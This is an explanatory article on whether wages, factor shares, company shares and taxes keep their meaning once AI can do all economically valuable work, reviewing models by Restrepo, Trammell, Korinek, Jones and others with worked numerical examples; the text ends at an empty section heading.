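# Whether wages, shares and taxes remain meaningful after transformative AI

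## The economic terms in dispute and how each could fail

In a modern economy, firms pay wages to workers and returns to the owners of capital, investors hold shares in companies, governments tax some of the income, and statisticians measure total output as gross domestic product (GDP). These terms took their present meaning when almost nothing could be made without human workers. Transformative AI, in its full sense, means machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, cognitive and physical, at a competitive cost. Economists and writers on the future of AI disagree about whether the terms would still describe anything that matters in an economy with such machines.

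The dispute began with a common saying among people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at all mental work): money will not matter once it arrives. A reply that spread through online AI forums argued the opposite. If data centers can stand in for employees, money buys results more easily than before, and people who live by their work lose their leverage. Academic economists came to the question more slowly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a review of the field, describes early work on AI as a prediction tool, later work on the automation of particular tasks, and only then research on AI that could transform growth itself. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organization, held a conference at Stanford on AI that could transform growth. The organizers, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek,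 write in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked participants to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed and to work out the consequences. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. One participant, Restrepo, concluded in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that labor's share of GDP would converge to zero. By early 2026 the economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had concluded that only heavy taxes on capital could then contain inequality. Critics answered that such models assume stable property and human consumers, which advanced AI might unsettle.

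### What counts as transformative AI

The strictest definitions cover every task. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, defines transformative AI as a set of algorithms that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the same wording. Restrepo's test for AGI is whether all economically valuable work can be done using compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems. Neither test determines what happens to pay, because neither includes cost. A robot that nurses very well at $500 an hour takes no work from a nurse who earns $50, so the definition at the head of this section includes a competitive cost.

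Other definitions set a lower bar. The survey behind *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and the investor Vinod Khosla has proposed 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft that collects many such proposals, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) point out that any such percentage has a weakness, because the tasks people do change as machines take some of them over. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800, so by that measure the transformation has already happened, and wages rose enormously during it.

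Definitions of transformative AI also differ on whether they include robotics. One proposal in the same draft is an AI that can do whatever a remote employee can do, which covers office work but not plumbing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that a shortage of robot bodies could favor manual workers over cognitive ones for a while. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, leaves rapid advances in robotics out of its model and stops at 2030 largely for that reason. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, so a paper on "transformative AI" can describe an economy in which people still do most of the work.

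The last group of definitions is based on AI's effects rather than its capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker on AI risk, requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) requires practically irreversible change across all of society. Some forecasters require output to grow by 30 percent a year. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), the published version of the 2024 draft, sets a lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2025), it requires total factor productivity to grow at three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that additional workers and capital do not explain. Korinek and Jones's group put its growth without AI at 1 percent a year, which would make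 the threshold 3 to 5 percent. An economy could reach that threshold with most adults still in paid jobs, and reaching it would not imply that wages will fall to near zero.

### What the terms mean today

A wage is the price of someone's work. Competition tends to bring it to the value of what the last hour hired adds to output, which economists call the marginal product of labor. Suppose bakers in a town earn $25 an hour, and a bakery there has two ovens. After the cost of flour and power, the first baker adds $80 worth of bread an hour, the second $50 and the third $30, because the ovens are filling up. A fourth would add $18, so the owner hires three. If the going wage fell to $15, she would hire the fourth, and if it rose to $40, she would let the third go. Every other employer makes the same calculation, and those who still gain from another worker bid wages up until the gain is gone.

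The first baker also earns $25, though her hour brings in $80. A wage therefore tracks what one more hour is worth, which can be far below what work as a whole is worth to society. Wages only tend toward this level, because a town's sole employer can pay less than the marginal product, and a union or a minimum wage can hold pay above the market rate. Wages also depend on what else the owner could buy. If a machine did a baker's hour of work for $2, nobody would have a commercial reason to pay a baker $25 for the same bread.

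Capital, in Trammell's usage, is everything productive besides labor, such as ovens, factories, computer chips and buildings. By the same logic, its return tends toward what one more unit of capital adds to output. People can own capital, sell it and build more of it, none of which they can do with workers, whose supply grows only as fast as the population.

The word "share" has two meanings here. A company share is a legal claim on part of a company, normally including a vote, a fraction of any dividends, and a fraction of whatever remains after creditors are paid. A factor share is a fraction of total income. The labor share goes to people for their work, and the capital share goes to owners of productive assets. Korinek and Jones's group set today's labor share at 60 percent. According to Trammell, the capital share in developed countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent.

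By definition, the average wage equals output per worker times the labor share. If output per worker is $150,000 and the labor share is 60 percent, the average wage is $90,000. A falling labor share therefore need not mean falling pay. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, while the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent. Multiplying these rounded figures (1.32 × 45/60) gives 0.99, so workers as a group would receive about as much as they would without AI, and nearly all the gain would go to owners of capital. Under full automation, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, expect output to grow explosively and the labor share to fall sharply, and find that wages may rise or fall.

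A tax base is whatever a tax applies to, such as payrolls, profits, purchases or land, and revenue is the rate times the base. A 30 percent tax on all labor income brings in 18 percent of national income when the labor share is 60 percent, but only 3 percent when the labor share is 10 percent.

### Substitutes, complements and a worked case

How the labor share changes as machines accumulate depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ. This is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. If σ is below 1, capital and labor are gross complements. As capital accumulates, its price falls proportionally more than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks. If σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and the capital share grows.

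The standard way to write this down is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K capital, L labor, and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight capital has. If each input earns its marginal product, the two factor shares stand in this ratio:

capital share / labor share = [a/(1−a)] · (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

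Choose units so that K and L both equal 1 at the start, and let *a* be 0.4, which makes the capital share 40 percent. Now multiply capital by ten and leave labor alone. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the ratio of the shares falls from 0.67 to 0.067 and the capital share drops to about 6 percent. At an elasticity of 2 the exponent is one half. The ratio rises by the square root of ten, to about 2.1, and the capital share climbs to about 68 percent. At exactly 1, where the formula takes a limiting form, the capital share does not move. The other results follow from the same formula:

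| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Wage | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | × 1.56 | × 2.44 | × 0.24 |
| 1 | 40% | × 2.51 | × 2.51 | × 2.51 |
| 2 | 68% | × 3.48 | × 1.86 | × 5.90 |

In the top row, the owners have ten times as much capital but earn a quarter of their former income from it. Labor is the bottleneck there, meaning that its scarcity limits output however plentiful everything else becomes. With this elasticity, no amount of capital could raise output above 1.67 times its starting level. In the bottom row, output has no such limit.

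The wage rises in every row, including the one where the labor share falls to 32 percent. In this formula more capital never lowers the wage, so a forecast of collapsing pay has to rest on something else, usually machines taking over tasks that only people could do before. Korinek and colleagues model this by splitting production into tasks. Within a task, capital and labor are perfect substitutes, and whichever is cheaper does the work. The tasks themselves are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. When AI automates a task, its whole wage bill moves to capital, however small the saving. The tasks people still do then become relatively expensive and take a larger share of spending, which partly restores the labor share. This offset lasts only while people still do some tasks, and none remain for them under the all-tasks definition of transformative AI.

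Past evidence supports the top row of the table. Trammell cites a literature review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, published between 1961 and 2017, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital is not highly substitutable for labor. The evidence on substitution across tasks is weaker. Korinek and colleagues take their 0.5 from work that compared three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge estimates on both sides of 1. All these estimates come from periods when machines could do only part of what workers do. Trammell accepts that substitutability was low in the past but expects this to end once robots and computers are capable enough, and the historical estimates cannot rule that out.

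### Three ways a term can fail

Claims that wages or money will "stop meaning anything" can refer to three quite different events.

One possibility is that a quantity reaches an unprecedented value while the term keeps its meaning. A wage of two cents an hour is still the price of an hour's work, and a payroll tax that raises almost nothing is still a tax. In Restrepo's model, for example, workers earn a wage throughout, and it converges to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce their output, which is what that compute could earn in its best other use. Ordinary economics can analyze such an outcome, however badly people might fare in it.

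A term can also fail because it no longer clearly refers to anything. Labor is usually defined as what people supply, and capital as the productive things they own. By that rule, a rented AI system is capital and the rent is its owner's income. The rule gives no clear answer for a system that finds its own customers, decides what to work on and keeps what it earns. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI as simultaneously a form of capital, a form of labor, an infrastructure, a general-purpose technology and an economic institution. Each description has some merit, but the labor and capital shares add up to 100 percent only if all income is assigned to one or the other. Statisticians would have to choose a convention for assigning it before more data could help. Real GDP, a price-adjusted index of the final goods and services an economy produces, could become similarly unclear if most of what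 people bought had no counterpart a few years earlier.

Finally, the institution behind a term can stop working. A company share is an entry in a register that courts honor, and a public benefit is a rule that an agency carries out. If the courts or the agency stop doing this, the holder may receive nothing even though the entry or rule remains on paper, as happened to owners of Russian companies after the 1917 revolution. A production function cannot show how likely this is, because it assumes that owners get paid.

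Evidence about one kind of failure may be of very little use in predicting another. A proof that the labor share tends to zero implies that nearly all income goes to capital, but not that a small shareholder will be able to collect any of it. Someone who buys shares today in case wages collapse is insured against an extreme value, but only if share ownership survives as an institution. The two risks may also be linked, since a government that now relies largely on taxes on work would have less money to run courts and pay benefits if wages collapsed, unless it had found another tax base.

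## Wages when machines can do all work

Restrepo concludes that the labor share converges to zero, but this alone does not determine how much people would earn. Their earnings depend on the steps of his model, in which computers can reproduce every kind of work.

### Restrepo's model

Each type of work in Restrepo's model has a compute requirement, α, the amount of compute needed to reproduce an hour of one person's work. AGI has arrived once α is finite for all types of work. This includes physical work, because Restrepo assumes that computers can control machinery and counts the energy they use as part of the requirement. He also assumes that enough compute could make up for the absence of a therapist's "human touch", so therapy has a high but finite α. Finally, he assumes that total compute grows without limit.

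Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of it also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow forever without more of it while its price stays moderate. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

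In the long run, compute does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that nursing is a bottleneck and only people do it. As compute grows, the supply of everything else expands while the hours of nursing stay fixed. An extra hour of nursing therefore rises in value until it is worth more than the compute that could provide it, and hospitals buy the compute. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck. People can keep doing supplementary work because its price never rises far enough to make the compute worth buying.

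This seems to conflict with Ricardo's theory of trade, in which two countries gain by specializing in different goods. Restrepo replies that full specialization does not always occur. When one country is much larger than the other, as compute is in this case, the larger country makes both goods and its costs set their prices.

After this point, an hour of human work is worth exactly the compute that it frees for other uses. Leaving aside supplementary work, which adds only a limited amount, output becomes

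Y = A · (Q + human compute)

where Q is the total amount of compute and A is the output from one more unit of it. "Human compute" is the amount of compute it would take to replace all workers, each in whichever of their tasks is hardest for computers. Before AGI, compute and labor multiplied each other, so more machines made each worker more productive. Now they simply add up.

Suppose a unit of compute produces $2 of output an hour, and 100 workers can do either bookkeeping, which takes 3 units of compute per worker to reproduce, or nursing, which takes 10. Nursing saves more compute, so all of them should be nurses. Each then earns 10 × $2 = $20 an hour, and together they do the work of 1,000 units of compute.

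| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Total wages per hour | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $20 | $2,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $20,000 | $20 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $200,000 | $20 | $2,000 | 1% |

The wage stays where it was, so workers gain nothing from further growth and the labor share falls toward zero.

How quickly the labor share would fall depends on how much compute there is compared with human brains. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for the world's computers, based on early 2023 data, and 10^15 to 10^18 for one brain. Eight billion brains would equal between 8,000 and 8 million times the compute of the world's computers. If compute doubled every year, it would catch up in 13 to 23 years, when the labor share could still be as high as 50 percent. Brain operations are only a rough proxy, since a machine might need far more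 or far less computation than a person to do the same job. The human share would be negligible under any of these estimates if compute reached Restrepo's long-run ceiling of 10^54.

### What happens to the level of wages

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before. If some of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn the old wages. In a competitive economy, people stay out of such a zone only if they earn at least as much elsewhere, so total wages cannot be lower than before.

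This holds for the total but not for each person, so an accountant may lose while a nurse gains. People in supplementary work that compute never takes over earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would replace them. Their pay does not rise as the economy grows.

The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In practice, a zone without AGI would need farmland and electricity, and it would have to outbid data centers for both. Restrepo concedes this, but he thinks the danger is limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He shows that even if it did not, the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise. Workers who rent their homes and own no land could still be worse off.

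### A wage ceiling that halves every year

Suppose $20 of compute can reproduce an hour of someone's work, and this cost halves every year. An employer who cares only about the result will pay no more than the compute costs, so the hourly wage can be at most $10 after one year and $5 after two, which is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. After ten years, it can be at most about 2 cents.

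Recent costs have fallen much faster than this. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of reports from the research institute Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $20 cost would fall below one cent in three years. The figure comes from benchmarks in math, science and games of skill, so it describes tasks that AI can already do. The cost of AI doesn't limit a nurse's wage until a machine can do her job.

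Whether a wage of 2 cents leaves a worker poor depends on what 2 cents buys. If the compute requirement of every kind of work halved each year, everything that machines make would become cheaper at the same pace, and after ten years 2 cents would buy about what $20 buys today. In Restrepo's formula, halving every compute requirement α doubles A, so the real wage does not change. A worker becomes poorer if the cost of having machines do her job falls faster than the cost of having them make what she buys, or if she spends much of her income on things like housing that depend on scarce land. In his model the halving eventually stops, because each α settles at a level above zero.

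The ceiling also depends on the price of compute. The cost of reproducing an hour of work is the number of units of compute it takes times the price of a unit. If each year the number of units halves but growing demand raises the price of a unit by 50 percent, the cost falls by only a quarter a year, and the ceiling after ten years is $1.13 instead of 2 cents. If the price of compute doubled every year, the ceiling would stay at $20.

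Demand has pushed up the price of compute recently. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel said that renting an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, costs more than it did three years earlier, even though much better chips now exist. He attributed this to smarter models, which make each hour on the chip more valuable. But Epoch AI found that the compute requirement fell 13-fold a year over the same period, much faster than chip rents rose. Over a longer period, demand did not keep up with supply. Trammell reads Moore's law pessimistically, as a sign that the value of computation has halved every 18 months because people were running out of uses for it.

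In Restrepo's extension of his model, AGI also does scientific research, and compute could stay expensive permanently because technology keeps improving. Better technology multiplies the output of every unit of compute and every worker, so the price of compute and the wage both rise with it. How fast they rise depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. If compute grows by 10 percent a year and technology by 5 percent, output grows by 15 percent a year and wages by 5 percent, while the labor share shrinks by almost a tenth of its value each year. This result requires that research never run out of discoveries and that no other input, such as land, become scarce.

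### The comparative-advantage argument

Many economists doubt that people would lose well-paid work even if machines were better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the ability to do something at a lower opportunity cost than others can. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In an hour's appointment, an AI doctor using one gigaflop of compute could provide $1,000 of value, while a human doctor provides only $200. But the same gigaflop could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so it is used for that and the human sees the patient.

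Econlib, an economics website, applies the argument to radiology. An AI could read thousands of scans instead of talking to one patient, so the radiologist does the talking and explaining. Smith adds that pay could rise a great deal, because if AI made people extremely rich, they would hardly notice spending $2,000 on a doctor's appointment.

Smith stressed when he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026 that he had only called this outcome possible. It requires a constraint that applies to AI and not to people, such as a shortage of compute or legal limits on the land and energy that data centers may use. He expects the shortage to last, partly because the cost of a chip factory doubles roughly every four years. He thinks cheaper compute would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for compute, so its opportunity cost would keep rising.

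A human engineer who sees a patient cannot do engineering in the same hour, so her time has an opportunity cost. A company that wants both a doctor and an engineer can run a second copy of its AI and pay only for the extra compute. That compute may be expensive as long as chips are scarce. But if manufacturers can keep making chips, they will do so until the price of compute is close to the cost of making and running the chips.

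Suppose that in Smith's example of the doctor, the price of a gigaflop falls to $50. The AI appointment, worth $1,000 to the patient, now costs $50. The human appointment is worth a fifth as much, and the patient could get that amount of care for $10 of compute, so the human doctor can charge at most $10. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but the theorem of comparative advantage only describes who does which work and sets no lower limit on pay. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same point about people keeping a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a direct reply to Smith, argues more generally that the theorem relies on simplifying assumptions that fail so far from the situations it was designed for.

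So Smith's argument is strongest while compute is scarce, as it may be now. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, compared with more than three billion human workers. But with efficient open models, the same chips could run billions of copies. The argument is much weaker if chip production catches up with demand, unless governments restrict data centers, as Smith recommends.

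The comparative advantage argument also leaves out the cost of working with people. If an hour of someone's work is worth 2 cents and it costs 10 cents to brief her and check the result, nobody will hire her at any wage. In the interview, Patel expects this cost to be large, because firms will design production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and exchange information in forms people cannot read. Trammell agrees and adds that a person who handles one step in ten could slow down production or make the whole product worse. For a similar reason, firms currently hesitate to hand nine tenths of a job to an unreliable AI. Licensing rules and the need for someone to take legal responsibility would still keep some people employed, though Trammell expects such barriers to be temporary. Some buyers may also prefer a human.

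### Wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, takes up the scarce inputs that Restrepo's main result leaves out. Barnett starts from a standard production function with land in it:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Here L is labor, K is capital, W is land and A is the level of technology (not the price of compute, as in Restrepo's formula). An AGI that can replace a worker in every task counts as labor, so deploying AGIs is like adding an enormous number of workers. In the short run, companies may be able to add AGIs much faster than they can build factories and railroads. If labor grew a hundredfold while capital stayed the same, and labor's exponent were 0.6, wages would fall by 84 percent. Barnett warns that this short-run argument is misleading on its own, because AGIs would also build infrastructure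 and improve technology.

Land is a more lasting constraint. If labor and capital both grow by a factor n while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of n^(−c), where c is land's share of income. If c is 0.1 and technology stands still, a thousandfold expansion of labor and capital cuts wages in half, and a millionfold expansion cuts them by three quarters. A fourfold improvement in technology would offset the larger loss. In this formula, wages fall slowly as labor and capital expand, but it assumes that land's share of income stays constant. Wages would fall faster if machines were a poor substitute for land.

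Barnett expects new technology to raise wages faster than additional AGIs lower them at first, but not forever, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows down, adding AGIs pushes wages down toward the cost of keeping the cheapest worker running. When all workers were human, this cost set a floor, since people who earned less than they needed to survive died and labor became scarcer. An AGI might need much less energy than a person for the same work, so wages could fall below the cost of a person's food. Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These are personal estimates rather than results of the formula.

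Smith accepts the mechanism. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but people still replaced them because the land and human effort they required became more valuable elsewhere. AI and people both need energy, and he thinks AI's owners could in principle bid up its price until ordinary people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent this. Smith and Barnett therefore disagree mostly about whether governments will step in and how hard it is to turn energy into compute, and much less about economic theory.

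People would not necessarily starve if wages fell below subsistence. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also have other income, such as from investments. The three run a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Their view assumes that people who have little besides their wages today will have some other income by then.

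### Tasks that resist automation

All of these arguments that pay will fall assume that machines can do every essential task. If people are still needed for even a few of them, wages could rise instead. Economists have long observed a milder version of this, called the Baumol effect. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers earn far more, because salons have to compete for workers with employers whose staff have become more productive. Work whose productivity grows most slowly therefore takes a growing share of spending.

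The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls bottleneck tasks "weak links". Computers can invert matrices at enormous speed, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) therefore expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes tasks strong complements. They calculate that if AI did half of today's paid work, about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 20 percent, because everything else would still take as long as before. With an elasticity of 0.5 the gain would be 50 percent, and with 0.75 GDP would more than triple. The calculation keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever the displaced workers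 could add there.

Over the long run, Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases, which have very different consequences for wages:

| What machines can eventually do | Capital share | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but a few percent of tasks | falls to zero | slows to the rate at which people improve | absorb all income, then grow slowly |
| Every task, but the last one only in the limit | stays near 36% | speeds up gradually | grow with output |
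| Every task by some date | rises to 100% | explodes | depend on the cost of machines |

The top row shows the opposite of Restrepo's result, and the only important difference in assumptions is whether a few percent of tasks stay human forever. Jones and Tonetti mention helping a confused patient with dementia through the night and rewiring an old building as possible examples of such tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes the same change directly in Restrepo's model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that physical skills people find easy are often hard for machines. If at least one essential physical task requires infinite compute, human labor persists however much compute there is. If compute has an upper limit, a very high requirement can be enough.

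How fast an economy would move through these cases is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". From this they infer that since 1950 machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation twofold, the lower bound drops to 0.1 points. With the original estimate, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If all machines improved as fast as computers have, incomes would become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks stayed human. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

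Rising wages during automation would not show which of the three cases applies. In the slower simulation, all three look the same for about 75 years. Pay could also diverge between occupations long before then. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, the wage for cognitive work is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would.

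Restrepo finds that workers can face the greatest risk of a sudden wage drop when the last essential task is automated. Until then, the people who do that task earn a premium because they are scarce. If compute is plentiful and nobody has worked out how to automate the task, the premium disappears as soon as someone does, and the wage drops to the cost of the compute. If compute is scarce instead, firms automate the task only when the wage has already reached the cost of replacing the worker, and pay then follows that cost without a jump.

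## Work that buyers want a human to do

In Restrepo's model, a therapist can charge no more than the cost of matching her results with compute. But some patients may still want a person in the room, even if a machine gets the same results. Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and is Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the relational sector in *What will be scarce?*. It consists of goods and services that are worth more to the buyer because a human helps provide them. He says his argument works only if people differ from horses. Riders cared about getting somewhere, so they gave up horses when something better came along, but replacing the human in relational work makes the product itself worth less.

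His main example in the interview with Patel is a doctor who fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and sees patients. Suppose machines take over everything except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them afterward. If patients pay more for her to do this than for a fully automated appointment, her job belongs to the relational sector.

If a fully automated appointment costs $5 and patients will pay $45 to hear the result from a person, she can charge up to $40 for her part, however well a machine could do it. But once machines do the diagnosing, many more people can do what remains, and competition among them may push the price far below $40. Imas cites work by the economists Autor and Thompson on this effect in warehouses, where more people qualified for the jobs and pay fell after inventory systems took over the harder parts of the work.

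Imas thinks that labor's share of income may shrink, but that people in rich countries would spend enough on relational work to keep that share well above zero.

### The art-print experiment

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested part of this idea with physical art prints. They told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI had made it. They also told some that it was the only copy and others that there were 500. Each bidder saw one combination and bid real money, under rules that gave them no reason to misstate what the print was worth to them.

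A human-made print was worth 44 percent more as the only copy than as one of 500, while an AI-made print was worth 21 percent more. Imas attributes the difference to buyers thinking of anything AI makes as reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies.

In the interview with Patel, Imas said instead that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. Both statements could be true if the 21 percent was too small to distinguish from zero, but he gives neither the number of bidders nor a margin of error. The percentages also measure how much exclusivity adds to a print's value, not how much a human maker adds. On the value of a human maker, Imas says only that when there was a single copy, bidders valued the human-made print much more highly than the AI one.

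People may also pay more for exclusivity when no human work is involved. In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. The product was the same either way, and the buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. A taste for exclusivity could therefore direct spending toward human work, but also toward beachfront land or old paintings.

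### How abundance could raise the labor share

If buyers do want human work, labor's share of income could even rise. Trammell sets out the mechanism in an essay for a research organization, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), although he doubts that it will win out. He assumes that people get satisfaction from two things:

u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this model, machine-made goods can give each person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so nobody needs human services to live well. Buyers shift their money until prices are proportional to the satisfaction they get from one more unit of each thing. Each doubling in the quantity of machine-made goods eventually cuts that extra satisfaction by more than half, so total spending on them falls relative to spending on human services, whose quantity cannot grow because each person can supply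 only so much.

With L fixed at 1 and investment left out, the formula gives these results:

| Machine-made goods per person | Price of one unit of human services, in machine-made goods | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

The labor share starts low because the formula leaves out all the work people now do to make ordinary goods. By the last row, people have so many machine-made goods that they would give up 810 units of them for one more unit of human services.

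In the same formula, human services are a luxury. When there are five units of machine-made goods per person, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human services, while extremely rich people spend about five sixths of their budgets on them.

Actual spending follows a similar pattern. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) used data on all US consumer spending and found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services. Imas also relies on the history of farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors,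 and changes in relative prices explain the rest.

A service can be labor-intensive simply because nobody has yet built a machine to provide it. We cannot tell from rich people's restaurant bills whether they are paying for human waiters or just for dinner. Trammell also points out that no product is fully automated yet. Even for computers and electronics, about half of the value goes to labor once the whole supply chain is counted. Past spending therefore cannot show what people would buy if most goods needed no labor.

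The mechanism also depends on people continuing to want human services. In Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Imas says that a third ice cream makes him worse off, but that people do not tire of status and exclusivity in the same way. When a host asks why computer-generated admirers could not satisfy the wish for status, he answers that evolution has made people seek the approval of other humans, but he calls the idea that this desire is insatiable a conjecture. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a technology newsletter's reply to Trammell and Patel, adds the example of courtship, where a perfect robot-made gift would hardly impress anyone.

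### New kinds of machine-made goods

Trammell's main reply is that machines will also make things that do not exist yet. He imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 who, thinking only of the goods he knows, predicts that once machines are plentiful, people will soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and will spend the rest of their money on singers. People did become far richer, but they spent the money on things he could not have imagined, and the share that goes to singers is still negligible. Today all of arts, entertainment and recreation makes up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

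Under the formula, ten units per person of a single kind of machine-made good raise the labor share to 99 percent. If the ten units were split equally between two kinds, each as desirable as the first, the labor share would be 35 percent. With ten kinds and one unit of each, it would be 1 percent. Wages in that last case would be a tiny part of a much larger economy, but they would not fall, since a unit of human services would buy as much as in the first row of the table.

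Only some new products have this effect. In an earlier talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell explains that a loaf of bread twice the usual size adds nothing that two loaves would not, while a smartphone offers something that no number of horses could. The labor share therefore depends on how quickly inventors create products that differ this much from existing ones, compared with how quickly machines make more of the existing ones.

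Imas thinks the right comparison is teaching, nursing, child care, therapy and hospitality, not singing. These fields together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since many of these people have jobs only because no machine can yet change a bandage or make a bed. Imas expects machines to take over such tasks and the personal part of the job to become what customers pay for. His example is Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided that this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas. One company's reversal could also mean that its machines were not good enough.

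They also disagree about whether the spending of today's rich is a guide to future spending. Imas points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food although they could afford anything a machine makes. Trammell replies that the rich of every period have spent more on human services because nobody had yet invented the goods they would have preferred. He argues that studying a medieval English lord with 40 times the average income would not tell us how an American on $40,000 spends money today. Imas answers that the lord, unlike a billionaire, had few mass-produced alternatives to turn down. This is a fair point about clothes and food, but not about goods that nobody has invented. Hubmer finds that technology has pushed the labor share down while rising incomes pushed it up, so his work does not settle the matter. Trammell expects new goods to win out over human services,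 but says it could go either way.

### Other scarce goods and the buyer's time

In the Forethought essay, Trammell lists things other than human services that machines cannot multiply, such as natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts and patented products. Any of these could absorb the money that people no longer spend on ordinary goods. US mining alone is 1.2 percent of GDP, about twice the wage bill of the arts sector. Governments may also keep buying weapons however many they have, because the aim is to have more than their rivals.

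A further problem is that enjoying human services takes time. If an hour with a live performer gives someone 1 unit of satisfaction and an hour with the best machine-made entertainment gives 2, he will skip the performance even if it is free. Trammell expects the same of people who prefer driverless taxis. This argument is strong for entertainment but weaker for Imas's example of a doctor, since hearing a diagnosis from a person takes about as long as hearing it from a machine.

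### A machine economy that trades with itself

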